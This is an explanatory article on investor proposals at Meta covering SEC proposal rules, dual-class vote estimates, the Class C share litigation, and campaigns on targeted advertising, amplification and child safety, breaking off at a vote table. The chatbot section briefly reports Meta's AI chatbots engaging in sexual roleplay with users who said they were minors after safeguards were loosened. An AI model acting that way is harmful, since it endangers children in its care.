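# Shareholder proposals at Meta by ICCR members and allied investors on algorithms, targeted advertising and generative AI

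## How a shareholder proposal reaches Meta's ballot and how the votes are counted

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, holds its annual meeting in May. Shareholders elect directors, ratify the auditor and vote on proposals from other shareholders. Since about 2019, religious and other investors have used these meetings to ask Meta to assess and disclose the harm that its advertising systems, recommendation algorithms and, more recently, generative AI may do. Many of these investors work through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US coalition that coordinates investors' engagement with companies. None of their proposals has passed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls about 61% of the votes and sides with the board.

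ICCR says it has more than 300 institutional investors as members, which together manage over $4 trillion across all their holdings, not just Meta shares. It also runs the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, through which a wider group of investors raises human rights issues with companies.

ICCR has three levels of membership (faith-based, associate and affiliate), and its directory lists the investors in the Meta campaigns at different levels. Mercy Investment Services, which invests for the Sisters of Mercy, is a faith-based member. As You Sow, a non-profit that files proposals on behalf of shareholders, is an associate. The affiliates include Arjuna Capital, an investment firm; Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy and voting service; and Open MIC, a non-profit that organises investors around technology and media companies. Affiliates are only loosely tied to ICCR, and they also include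 Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser whose recommendations the filers hope to win. ICCR coordinates, but the individual investor owns the shares and signs the proposal.

### From filing to vote

An investor known as the lead filer submits the proposal and negotiates over it, and co-filers often add their names. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the meeting. The filer must have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting argument may total up to 500 words and must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the last proxy statement, which for Meta's 2027 meeting means mid-December 2026. Filers nearly always word the proposal as a request, because Delaware,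 where Meta is incorporated, lets a company's board run the company, and a binding instruction would give Meta a reason to exclude the proposal.

Meta can then put the proposal on the ballot, negotiate its withdrawal or try to exclude it. To exclude it, Meta needs one of the grounds listed in the rule, such as that the proposal deals with ordinary business or that Meta has already implemented it. For decades, companies tested their grounds with a no-action request, in which they asked the SEC's staff to agree not to object to the exclusion. The staff ruled on requests from Meta in 2022, during the campaign over advertising and amplification.

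The surviving proposals go into the proxy statement with the board's reply. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), dated 16 April for a meeting on 27 May, carried ten shareholder proposals, all of which the board opposed. The board generally argues that Meta already has a policy on the matter, already publishes information on it and has a board committee overseeing it, so shareholders would gain nothing more from the requested report.

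In the weeks before the meeting, the board and the filers try to persuade the large funds that hold much of the ordinary stock. Proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis recommend to those funds how to vote. Filers answer the board in exempt solicitations, letters that argue for a vote without asking for anyone's proxy. In April 2026, the Illinois State Treasurer, a Meta shareholder as trustee of a college savings fund, sent one asking shareholders to support a proposal that Meta publish its voting results by share class (Frerichs, 2026, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*).

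### How the SEC has narrowed the route

Most of these steps have become harder for filers since the start of 2025. In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M and withdrew its 2021 guidance. Under that guidance, a proposal on an issue of broad importance to society could avoid the ordinary-business exclusion. The staff now asks whether the issue is significant for the particular company. Advertising and recommendation systems are clearly central to Meta's business, which helps filers meet this test. But the closer a proposal comes to the core product, the easier it is to describe as a matter for management.

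In November 2025 the SEC staff announced that it would stop giving its view on most no-action requests for the season running to 30 September 2026. It would still respond to claims that state law did not permit a proposal at all. Companies still had to notify the SEC before omitting a proposal, but they no longer needed the staff's agreement, and a filer who objected had to go to court. Early in 2026 the staff also began objecting to voluntary filings of exempt solicitations, which are letters to other shareholders. Investors who hold more than $5 million of a company's stock must file these letters with the SEC. Smaller holders used to file them voluntarily because doing so reached other investors at almost no cost. Small religious funds can still post a letter on a website, but fewer people will see it there.

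The largest change, which the SEC proposed on 16 September 2026 but has not adopted, would rescind Rule 14a-8 outright. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), first gives the Commission's view that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the SEC. It adds that the original justifications for the rule have not held up or carry less weight today. It also objects that the rule affects dealings between companies and shareholders in unintended ways, forces the SEC to make judgments about state law, and has kept states and companies from working out their own arrangements.

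If the rule goes, state law and each company's governing documents will determine whether a proposal gets into the proxy statement. Delaware has no statute requiring a company to include one, and Zuckerberg's votes give him the decisive say over Meta's governing documents. An investor could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself or pay to send out separate proxy materials. The SEC would also give companies more discretion to vote the proxies they hold on proposals that are raised at the meeting but missing from their materials, although shareholders could opt out for their own shares.

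ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, replied the same day in *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (Wokaty, 2026), calling the proposal "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders". He argued that ICCR's members have engaged companies in this way for over 50 years, and that many practices companies now treat as routine risk management came out of that engagement. His argument responds to the SEC's policy reasons, but it can't settle whether the Commission ever had the authority to make the rule, a question that may well end up in court.

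ICCR followed with a formal letter on 23 September, a day after the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), according to the comment file for the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The comment period lasts 60 days from publication in the Federal Register, and the SEC's online form, *Submit Comments on S7-2026-32* (2026), was still online on 18 November. Rescission needs a further Commission vote, so investors were preparing their 2027 proposals under a rule that was still in force but might be rescinded.

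### Share classes and the independent vote

Meta has two classes of voting stock. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. According to Frerichs, this gives him about 61% of the voting power with roughly 14% of the economic interest.

The company publishes only combined totals, so anyone outside it has to estimate how the other shareholders voted. For the 2026 proposal to end the dual-class structure, for example, Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 1,312,681,056 votes for and 3,647,675,248 against. Dividing the votes for by the sum of the two gives the official vote, 26.5%.

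The estimated independent vote excludes Zuckerberg's votes. *Meta AGM Results*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov, calculates it for every item on the ballot, using the proxy statement's figure of 3,418,879,127 votes held by Zuckerberg. Subtracting these from the "against" column leaves about 229 million votes against and raises support to 85.2%.

| Dual-class proposal, May 2026 | For | Against | Share for |
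|---|---|---|---|
| Official vote | 1,312,681,056 | 3,647,675,248 | 26.5% |
| Zuckerberg's votes removed | 1,312,681,056 | 228,796,121 | 85.2% |
| If every voting Class A share had been in favour | 1,545,150,185 | 3,423,074,920 | 31.1% |

The method assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. Frerichs states the same assumption, and the vote totals support it. Zuckerberg's shares carry 3.4 billion votes, more than the 1.3 billion votes in favour or the 8 million abstentions, so he voted against unless he split them. The same reasoning applies to every shareholder proposal on the 2026 ballot.

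The remaining votes are not fully "independent," since they include those of the other directors and executives, but this matters little here. Removing all the Class B votes at the meeting, not just Zuckerberg's, gives a result of 85.4%.

Estimates of outside support sometimes differ by source. For the 2025 vote on the same subject, Frerichs estimates 82.4%, while NorthStar Asset Management, the ICCR affiliate that filed the proposal, gives 88% without explaining its method. This gap of more than five points is a good reason to distrust small year-to-year changes, particularly when the figures come from different sources.

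The last row of the table shows that the filers cannot win a majority without Zuckerberg's support. Holders of 1,758,006,749 Class A shares were represented at the meeting. There were 212,856,564 broker non-votes, which are shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions. These count towards the quorum, but the broker may not vote them on a contested matter. Assuming they were all Class A shares, about 1.55 billion remain. If the holders of all these remaining shares had backed the proposal, it would still have lost, with 31% of the vote. Even if every outstanding share had been voted, shareholders other than Zuckerberg would have cast only about 39% of the votes.

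At the 2026 turnout, a proposal's support among independent holders is a little over three times its official result. An official result of 10% means about a third of them supported it, and 16% means a majority did.

This ceiling also affects which proposals can come back. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on in the past three years if the latest official vote was below 5% when the subject has come to one vote in the past five years, 15% after two votes, or 25% after three or more. With a ceiling of 31%, a proposal at Meta needs 16%, 48% or 80% of the independent vote to meet those thresholds. To be sure of a place on the ballot year after year, it therefore needs four in five independent votes, far more than the rule requires at a company without a controlling holder.

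### Why file a proposal that cannot win

At most companies, a board that ignores a majority vote risks opposition at the next director election. Meta's directors face little such risk. John Elkann, one of two directors who attended fewer than 75% of their meetings in 2025, won re-election in 2026 with 82.7% of the official vote. *Meta AGM Results* puts his support at 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares.

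The vote still informs the board and strengthens the filer's position in later talks. In 2024 SHARE, a Canadian shareholder association and ICCR associate, proposed with the United Church of Canada Pension Plan that Meta's lead independent director should be able to put items on the board's agenda over Zuckerberg's objection. The proposal failed, but by SHARE's own count almost 60% of non-insider votes were in favour, and SHARE said it would use the result to continue its discussions with the board. Meta reports meeting with more than 50 shareholders, who together hold around 40% of its outstanding shares, before the 2026 vote. AI, platform integrity and youth safety were among the main topics. Filers seek votes from the same kind of investors, and a fund that has just voted against the board on one of those topics can cite that vote in its meeting with Meta. Neither vote counts nor a list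 of meetings can establish how far such pressure has changed anything at Meta.

### The proposals on share structure and vote disclosure

NorthStar has asked Meta for 12 years running to move to one vote per share. In its 2026 proposal, it requests a plan to phase out Class B's extra rights within seven years or another period the board can justify. The board replied that it regularly reviews the capital structure, that the structure lets directors and management focus on the long term, and that independent directors look after all shareholders' interests.

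The second point has some merit. Even SHARE, a critic of the arrangement, concedes that founder control can shield a company from short-term pressure and make room for long-term research. But the board could use this argument to justify the structure in any year, whatever the results.

NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Opposition Statement* (2026) responds to each of the board's claims. It counters the board's long-term case with two March 2026 jury verdicts over harm to young users, one for $375 million; a $190 million settlement of claims that directors had failed to oversee data practices properly; and more than $80 billion in losses since 2020 at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division. This is weaker evidence about share structure than it looks, because companies with one vote per share also lose lawsuits and waste money, and NorthStar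 concedes that Meta's stock had risen more than 18% over the year. Its reply on independence is stronger, because directors who owe their seats to one shareholder can't easily act as a check on him, even if they are formally independent, and Elkann's re-election shows how little the other holders' votes count.

The second proposal is much more modest. It would leave voting rights unchanged and have Meta report vote totals separately for Class A and Class B starting in 2027. Frerichs points out that Duluth Trading and Salem Media in the United States already do this, as do Power Corporation and Cogeco in Canada, and that the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large asset owners, recommends it. The board answers that Meta already discloses its capital structure and who owns the shares. Those disclosures show investors who could outvote whom, but not how Class A holders voted.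 The subtraction above gives a close estimate, so the main gain would be an official figure in place of competing estimates.

Support for disclosing votes by share class has been steady. The proposal won 17.13% of the official vote in 2024, its first appearance in this run, according to *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, an entry in the resolution database of PRI, an international investor network. In 2026 it won 20.1%, or 64.7% excluding Zuckerberg's votes. Since shareholders have voted on the subject three years in a row and the last result was under 25%, Meta could exclude a fourth version from its 2027 ballot. The dual-class proposal, at 26.5%, was just above that threshold.

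### The Class C plan

While outside shareholders were voting to end the dual-class structure, Zuckerberg could also lose his majority more slowly by selling shares. A Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when he sells it. Based on the 2026 figures, he could sell roughly 110 million Class B shares, about a third of his holding, before he dropped below half of the votes.

In the autumn of 2026 Meta announced a plan that would let Zuckerberg sell stock without giving up votes. Every shareholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own, and more than 2.5 billion of these would start trading on 19 January 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). If Zuckerberg eventually sold all his Class C shares, and they had the same claim on profits as the old shares, his economic interest would fall from about 14% to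 about 7%, but he would keep his voting majority.

Two pension funds of the Steamfitters Local 449 union and two individual investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 27 October, on behalf of the Class A holders. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all 12 directors of approving unfair terms. They say he wanted cash for a proposed California wealth tax and "bullied" the special committee negotiating for the company by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave the state. He first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". The terms he and the committee agreed on would let him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once.

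Meta, by contrast, presents Class C as a way to pay for AI infrastructure, according to Scott (2026) in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*. The company stresses that the board approved the plan unanimously on the advice of independent directors.

By mid-November Meta had agreed to issue no Class C shares while the litigation lasts, so the January date no longer applies to them. The court had first set an injunction hearing for early January and rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the 19th, as Law360 reported in *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. It has now combined ten suits into one case, with a trial in April 2027. The change to Meta's charter still takes effect on 19 January, according to Dobler (2026), in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*. The plaintiffs can cite a recent precedent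 in which the same court blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The court has also let Cloudflare seek immediate review of that injunction, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

Whichever side wins the trial, votes at Meta's 2027 meeting will be counted as they were in 2026, because Class C shares carry no votes. The trial will decide whether Zuckerberg can keep selling stock for years without moving the 31% ceiling closer to a majority.

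## Targeted advertising and algorithmic amplification

Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and its automated systems use data about each person to choose which ads to show them. For the 2022 annual meeting, Mercy Investment Services asked Meta to have outside experts assess how this targeted advertising affects human rights and to publish the resulting human rights impact assessment (HRIA). The US province of the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, a Catholic order, and the Canadian fund manager NEI Investments co-filed the proposal, according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *The 2022 Facebook Resolutions* (2022). Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit that grades technology companies on human rights, helped prepare the proposal and later wrote about it in *Meta shareholders push for better governance of human rights risks*.

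### How targeting can harm people

Mercy Investment Services (2022) began its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* with how Meta targets ads. Meta gathers large amounts of personal and behavioural data, and its algorithms infer more about each user from that data, then decide which ads the user sees.

That decision can be discriminatory. If the system learns that young men are more likely to click on a job ad, it may stop showing the ad to women and older people, who never find out about the job. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development have all sued Meta over its ad systems.

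Targeting also gives Meta a reason to collect more data than users expect or want. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019. Mercy's 2023 letter to shareholders cites another fine, of nearly €400 million, which Meta received in January of that year for breaking EU data rules on targeted ads.

Governments and political groups can buy the same advertising tools as businesses. In March 2022, members of Congress from both parties asked Meta how a Chinese state broadcaster had been able to run Facebook ads with pro-Russian talking points about the war in Ukraine.

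In July 2021 Meta said advertisers could target under-18s only by age, gender and location. Mercy cited later reporting that Meta's systems still used its other data to work out which teenagers were most vulnerable to a given ad. So limiting advertisers' options may not limit how Meta's systems choose which teenagers see an ad, and outsiders cannot easily inspect that process.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Mercy wrote that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had shown that Meta knew targeted ads were bad for mental health and body image. But the best-known research in her leak was about Instagram's effects on teenage girls, not its ads.

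These harms are also the basis of a financial argument, because Meta gets 98% of its revenue from advertising. A ban would therefore hurt it more than a company with several lines of business. Mercy listed 11 bills then before Congress, including one that would have stopped platforms from using some personal and behavioural data to target people. Fines matter much less. The €400 million penalty was under half a percent of the roughly $113 billion that Meta earned from ads in 2022. The financial case therefore depends on how likely lawmakers are to restrict targeting. Mercy also pointed to a fall of more than 20% in Meta's share price over the year to April 2022, though it conceded that correlation is not causation.

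### What the investors asked for

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights published the first version as *Human Rights Impact Assessment*. It called for an independent study of the "actual and potential human rights impacts" of Meta's targeted advertising policies and practices, which Meta was to publish by June 2023. Meta could leave out confidential material and anything relevant to litigation. The litigation exception might have excluded much of the relevant material, because many of the lawsuits were about ad targeting.

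The investors did not prescribe a method for the assessment, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Meta endorses, outline one. Under these principles, a company should identify the harm it may do, prevent or reduce it, and account for the results. For advertising, an assessor would need to find out who sees or misses ads for jobs and housing, what data affects this, and who could abuse the tools. The assessor would then judge how serious each harm is and how much risk remains after Meta's safeguards.

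Meta had already commissioned studies of this kind on its operations in Myanmar, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Indonesia, and on its plans for encryption. In 2022 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' rights, including their freedom of expression. Meta published progress reports on BSR's recommendations, but PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Meta* says these contained little evidence of action. Mercy estimated that an assessment of advertising would cost less than 0.01% of Meta's cash, or under $4.8 million in 2022.

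For 2023, the filers made the same request with a deadline one year later. In the text from NEI Investments, they replaced the passages on Haugen and teenagers with two newer complaints. They wrote that Meta's first human rights report had "virtually ignored" targeted advertising. They also cited an audit of seven platforms by the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education, which found that Meta told the public too little about its ads and how it targets them.

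Mercy led the filing again in 2024, according to a summary of its letter by the trading platform Moomoo (2024). The filers asked about Meta's "use of artificial intelligence systems" to drive targeted advertising, in a text also published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Earlier versions had called the same technology "algorithmic systems", so the wording changed more than the subject. Read strictly, the new request was slightly narrower, since it put the AI systems first and Meta's advertising policies second.

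The filers also made a new argument based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans or limits some kinds of targeting and requires large platforms to share data with regulators and researchers. They reasoned that because Meta already collected information for Europe, it could more easily carry out a worldwide assessment. This argument holds only in part, because the EU reports they cited include details such as the number of content moderators, which would do little to help determine whether an ad system discriminates.

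### Meta's attempt to keep the proposals off the 2022 ballot

Meta asked the SEC's staff to let it exclude the first HRIA proposal and four others, which dealt with the metaverse (Meta's virtual reality project), civil rights, the external costs of misinformation, and the enforcement of content rules. Ranking Digital Rights reported that the staff refused all five requests. The staff did let Meta omit a proposal on lobbying, and another filer withdrew a proposal on employee share ownership after Meta promised to adopt parts of it.

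Meta sought to exclude the proposal for a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) under the ordinary business exclusion. It argued that Mercy was imposing its own preferences on advertising strategy, a "complex and strategic" matter for managers. It also had a precedent from 2021, when SEC staff let Disney exclude a proposal about the effects of advertising on social media. Mercy and NEI answered that Disney is just one of many advertisers buying such ads, while Meta runs the advertising system and depends on it for revenue.

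The correspondence over the metaverse proposal shows the legal test in more detail. Meta's lawyers cited the two considerations behind the ordinary business exclusion: some tasks are so basic to running a company that shareholders cannot practically oversee them, and shareholders should not micromanage complex matters. They added that a proposal about ordinary business can be excluded even if it asks for a report instead of a change in policy. They also called the harms theoretical because the products did not yet exist, a defence Meta could hardly have used for advertising. In a brief reply, SEC (2022) staff said the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters".

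The staff reached these decisions under the 2021 guidance, which they have since withdrawn. In August 2026 the SEC permanently ended no-action rulings, which it had already halted, according to As You Sow's *Shareholders Warned Meta's Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026). As You Sow, which filed the proposal on content rules, argues that Meta could now drop such a proposal on its own authority.

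### The board's answer and Meta's human rights reports

Once the HRIA proposal was on the ballot, the board argued that Meta would assess its main human rights risks anyway. Mercy welcomed this in 2022 but asked why the board opposed the proposal if the assessment would cover advertising properly. The question implied that it would not, but that inference is shaky, since a board might plan to study advertising and still object to an outside assessor, a fixed deadline or full publication.

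By 2023 Mercy had more specific objections. It objected that Meta had not committed to naming targeted advertising as a major risk, that the assessment would be internal, and that there was no sign Meta would publish the results. Meta's director of human rights policy did not address these objections when she replied to questions about that year's proposals. Her reply, *Meta response concerning 2023 AGM shareholder proposals* (Sissons, 2023), referred readers to the proxy statement and the company's human rights report.

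Meta had published the first of these reports on 14 July 2022, seven weeks after the first HRIA vote. It covered 2020 and 2021 and summarised two outside assessments, one of them on the Philippines (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta publishes first annual human rights report*, 2022). That September, two staff members of Ranking Digital Rights wrote that Meta still did not report on the human rights effects of its targeting systems and published no data on how it enforced its advertising policies (Rydzak and Ucciferri, *RDR affirms Meta can do better if they try*, 2022). Their organisation had helped with the proposal, so they were not neutral, but readers can easily check the complaint against Meta's later reports.

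Those reports show that Mercy was partly wrong. Meta carried out its company-wide assessment in 2022 with an outside organisation, BSR, and published the key findings in its next human rights report. The assessment identified eight areas of risk, including the three in which Mercy had said targeting does harm: privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and participation in elections.

Mercy's criticism holds up better on advertising itself. Meta's fourth *Human rights report*, for 2024, gives examples of the risks the company found in each area and what it did about them. Under privacy, it lists generative AI models that process personal data in unexpected ways, and harmful content or behaviour on Meta's apps. Under equality, it lists hateful content and languages that are hard to moderate. Under elections, the examples include foreign interference and threats against candidates. None of the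 examples in these areas concerns how Meta decides who sees an ad. The overview mentions advertising only in relation to what ads may contain, such as a rule on recalled goods.

Meta describes the examples as illustrative, so the full assessment may have considered targeting. The company could also reasonably rank incitement to violence above job ads that aren't shown to older workers. But investors cannot tell from these examples whether Meta weighed the risks of targeting and found them minor, or never examined them closely. A human rights impact assessment of advertising would have shown which. Meta's reports cover a broader subject and leave the investors' question largely unanswered.

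### Falling support and a possible reason for the end of the campaign

The official results come from three entries in PRI's database: *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Targeted Advertising at Meta* and *Human rights impact assessment on AI systems driving targeted advertising*.

| Year | Subject of the HRIA | Official vote | Estimated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
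| 2022 | Targeted advertising | 23.8% | about 78% |
| 2023 | Targeted advertising | 17.0% | about 55% |
| 2024 | AI systems behind targeted advertising | 14.5% | about 46% |

The 2024 estimate excludes all Class B votes. The 2022 estimate scales up the official result by the ratio As You Sow found for its own proposal at the same meeting, which received 19.2% of the vote officially and 63.1% of independent votes. Applying the 2022 and 2024 ratios to the 2023 result gives 56% and 54%. The estimates could be off by a few points, but that would not change the trend. Support for the proposal fell from more than three-quarters of independent votes in 2022 to slightly less than half in 2024.

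Some investors saw the proposal as a way to get better information. EFG Asset Management, which voted for it in 2023, said an independent assessment would help shareholders judge how Meta manages the risks of targeted advertising. The reasons other investors stopped supporting it are less clear. Meta's new human rights reports may have satisfied some of them, and repeating much the same arguments each year may have made the proposal less persuasive.

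The HRIA proposal did not return in 2025, probably because of the resubmission rule. It had cleared the thresholds for its first two votes, but its third vote, at 14.5%, was well short of the required 25%, so Meta could have excluded a fourth version. Even the 2022 result would have fallen just short of 25%. This explanation is inferred from the vote results and does not come from Mercy.

A different proposal on advertising did reach the 2025 ballot. Its filer asked the board to report on what data Meta collects, how long it keeps the data, how users consent, how data moves between its apps, and how Meta uses it to target ads. The request also covered audits of the effects on privacy, but it did not require an outside assessor or directly address discrimination or political manipulation. The filer cited a study of more than 5,000 apps in which Facebook and Instagram tied as the most invasive.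 PRI's *Report on data collection and advertising practices at Meta* names no lead filer, so there is no good basis for calling the proposal a continuation of Mercy's campaign.

The proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommended voting for this proposal in its *Proxy Paper* (2025), but the proposal officially won only 10.9% of the vote, or roughly a third of independent votes. A 2026 proposal, which appears in PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, addressed Meta's use of chatbot conversations to personalise ads.

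### Content standards and amplification

Meta's ranking and recommendation systems also determine how many people see ordinary posts. Investors call the extra reach some posts gain this way algorithmic amplification, and worry that it favours hateful or false content. Shareholders held the main vote on this subject at the 2022 meeting, where they also voted for the first time on a human rights impact assessment (HRIA).

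As You Sow filed that proposal on behalf of the investor Thomas Van Dyck. It had withdrawn an earlier one after Meta promised reforms, most visibly a "Transparency Center" with figures on how many posts the company removes for breaking its Community Standards. As You Sow's *Meta Platforms Inc (formerly Facebook)* (2021) asked the board to explain why enforcement of those standards had been "ineffective" at controlling the spread of hate speech, disinformation and incitement to violence. It suggested that independent computer scientists test how well Meta's algorithms find and remove such content, and that Meta examine how following broadcasters' rules would affect its revenue.

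The proposal officially received 19.2% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Community Standards Enforcement*, and As You Sow estimated its share of the independent vote at 63.1%. The proposal addressed amplification only indirectly, because the computer scientists would have tested the systems that remove posts, not the ones that recommend them. A platform could remove most banned posts and still promote divisive ones that break no rule. As You Sow put the same request to shareholders again in 2023 (*Report on Enforcement of Community Standards and User Content*, 2023).

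In its 2024 resolution *Risks and Benefits of Limiting Political Advertising and Enhancing Content Moderation*, As You Sow complained that Meta sold targeted political ads and had abandoned measures it once used to stop the amplification of false information around an election. The complaint connected targeted advertising with amplification, since Meta's systems both deliver paid political messages and determine how widely unpaid ones spread.

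After Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle claims over harm to young users, As You Sow presented the 2022 proposal as an early warning about child safety. The proposal's supporting text mentioned Instagram's effects on teenage girls and the exploitation of children. But the proposal requested a report on hate speech, disinformation and dangerous content in general, so the 63% vote was not specifically about child safety.

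Two other proposals dealt with users outside the United States. One, the *Content Moderation shareholder proposal* (2024), argued that Meta spent too little on moderating content in languages other than English, in a year when some 2.6 billion people were due to vote. It said Meta had reportedly planned advertising safeguards for the US elections but had published nothing similar for non-Western countries.

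In 2026 shareholders voted on whether Meta should report on how well it prevents moderation failures from contributing to mass human rights abuses in conflict areas, particularly Gaza. The filers argued that Meta suppressed peaceful pro-Palestinian posts while letting calls for violence against Palestinians spread. They also cited tests in which Meta quickly approved ads that supported ethnic cleansing. Management replied that Meta already had a process for human rights due diligence, according to 7amleh's *Meta Investors Call for Accountability on Alleged Human Rights Violations* (2026). 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, supported the proposal along with Azzad Asset Management.

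The result was 4.2% officially and 13.6% without Zuckerberg's votes, based on the totals Meta reported. That is low enough for Meta to exclude another proposal on the subject. Support has also fallen for proposals on hate speech. In 2025, a proposal on antisemitism and hatred of LGBTQ+ and disabled people won 14.6%, according to PRI's *Report on hate targeting marginalized communities at Meta*, which is about 47% of the independent vote. In 2026, a proposal on antisemitism and online hate won 6.6%, or about 21% of the independent vote. The requests differed too much for these figures to measure a steady decline, but no proposal on hate speech or content moderation in either year came near the 63% that As You Sow reported for 2022.

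## Child safety

ICCR members' longest campaign at Meta is about child safety. Proxy Impact has led it since 2019 on behalf of Lisette Cooper, an investment executive, and has had a proposal on every ballot from 2020 to 2026. The Maryknoll Sisters and the Dominican Sisters of Caldwell, New Jersey, co-filed the first proposal, according to ICCR's *Shareholders Raise Alarm at Facebook Annual Meeting* (2020).

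The filers first asked for a report on encryption and sexual exploitation, then for figures showing whether harm had fallen, and in 2026 for a study of tying executive pay to child safety. Support peaked at 59% of the independent vote in 2024 and fell to 11% in 2026, two months after juries found against Meta in two child safety trials.

### Encryption and sexual exploitation

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to extend end-to-end encryption to all its messaging services. Only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message, so the company's systems can't search it for child sexual abuse material. Police rely heavily on those systems. Facebook's platforms accounted for 15.8 million of the 16.8 million reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, received that year. NCMEC estimated that encryption without new safeguards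 could hide 70% of the cases that companies were detecting.

The filers asked the board to report by February 2021 on the risk that encryption and similar tools would increase the sexual exploitation of children. They didn't oppose encryption itself. Proxy Impact's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2020) suggested checking users' ages, keeping under-18s off encrypted messaging, and scanning messages for known abuse images just before encrypting them. A drawback of scanning is that a tool that searches private messages for one kind of image could search them for others.

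The board replied with a list of its policies, detection tools and partnerships with police and charities. The filers accepted that this work was real, but it didn't answer their question about encryption. Facebook's head of global policy management, Monika Bickert, couldn't answer it either, telling a British House of Commons hearing in January 2021 that she expected the number of reports to fall but did not know by how much. Proxy Impact's 2021 letter to shareholders included some evidence on this point: referrals fell by 46% when Facebook stopped scanning in the EU for three weeks.

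The filers repeated the request in 2021 and 2022. They had first asked Facebook for a meeting in December 2019, and got their first call in May 2021. Verizon, Apple, AT&T and Alphabet had been willing to talk about the issue, and investors had withdrawn or held back proposals at those companies.

Meta began encrypting Messenger around the end of 2023. According to Proxy Impact's figures, Meta's reports to NCMEC then fell by 6.9 million, from 30.7 million. This drop of about 22% was much smaller than the 70% forecast.

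### Why the filers wanted figures on harm

The filers' 2023 proposal also covered mental health, bullying and privacy. They asked the board to adopt targets and publish annual figures showing whether Meta had achieved "actual harm reduction to children", in the words of PRI's *Report on child safety impacts and actual harm reduction at Meta*. They used the same wording in 2024 and a slightly looser version in 2025.

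The shareholders' reasoning developed in response to the board's earlier replies. A list of safety tools shows that a company is acting, but not whether children are safer. For instance, Facebook could say that it had made 20.3 million abuse reports in 2020, but not how many incidents its tools had prevented. Similarly, Meta presented Instagram's special accounts for teenagers as a protection, while Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, said they still recommended sexual, racist and violent content. Regular figures on what teenagers see would do much to settle that dispute.

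The filers treated the rise in abuse reports before 2024 as a sign of growing harm, and the fall after encryption as a sign of hidden harm. Both readings may be right, but then investors cannot use the number of reports to judge whether children are safer, because more reports can mean more abuse or better detection.

Proxy Impact also misapplied one of the board's figures. Facebook had estimated that more than 75% of the accounts it reported over a few months had shared abusive material without malicious intent. Proxy Impact replied that the other 25% amounted to over 5 million malicious cases. It had applied a percentage of accounts to the number of reports, but one account can generate many reports.

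Surveys of children are a better measure because the results don't depend on how much Meta detects. Meta has already run one internally, which found that one in eight users under 16 had experienced unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days, according to Business Wire's *Investors will vote on child safety resolution at Meta's Annual General Meeting*. Publishing that figure every year would come close to what the filers wanted.

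### Recommendation algorithms and chatbots

The filers blame Meta's algorithms for two kinds of harm, one of which is helping abusers find each other. The 2024 proposal, in PRI's *Child Safety Online at Meta*, cited a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Instagram's recommendations guided paedophiles to people selling abuse material. A recommendation system can do this without recognising the material, by learning that people who follow one account tend to be interested in another.

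The other harm is compulsive use. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) describes how endless feeds remove the natural stopping point and how unpredictable rewards keep users looking for the next one. Likes encourage teenagers to compare themselves with others, and disappearing posts make them afraid of missing something. Removing banned content would not address these effects, which is one reason the filers wanted to measure harm more broadly.

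Shareholders added AI chatbots to their case in 2025. In April, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual roleplay with users who said they were minors. Proxy Impact adds that Meta had loosened the chatbots' safeguards to increase traffic, and that Zuckerberg had overruled staff who objected. It also cites a rise in NCMEC reports of child exploitation involving generative AI, from 4,700 in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2025. Those reports cover the whole industry, so they are weak evidence about Meta's own chatbots.

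### The votes

| Year | Request | Official vote | Estimated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Report on encryption and exploitation | 12.6% | about 43% |
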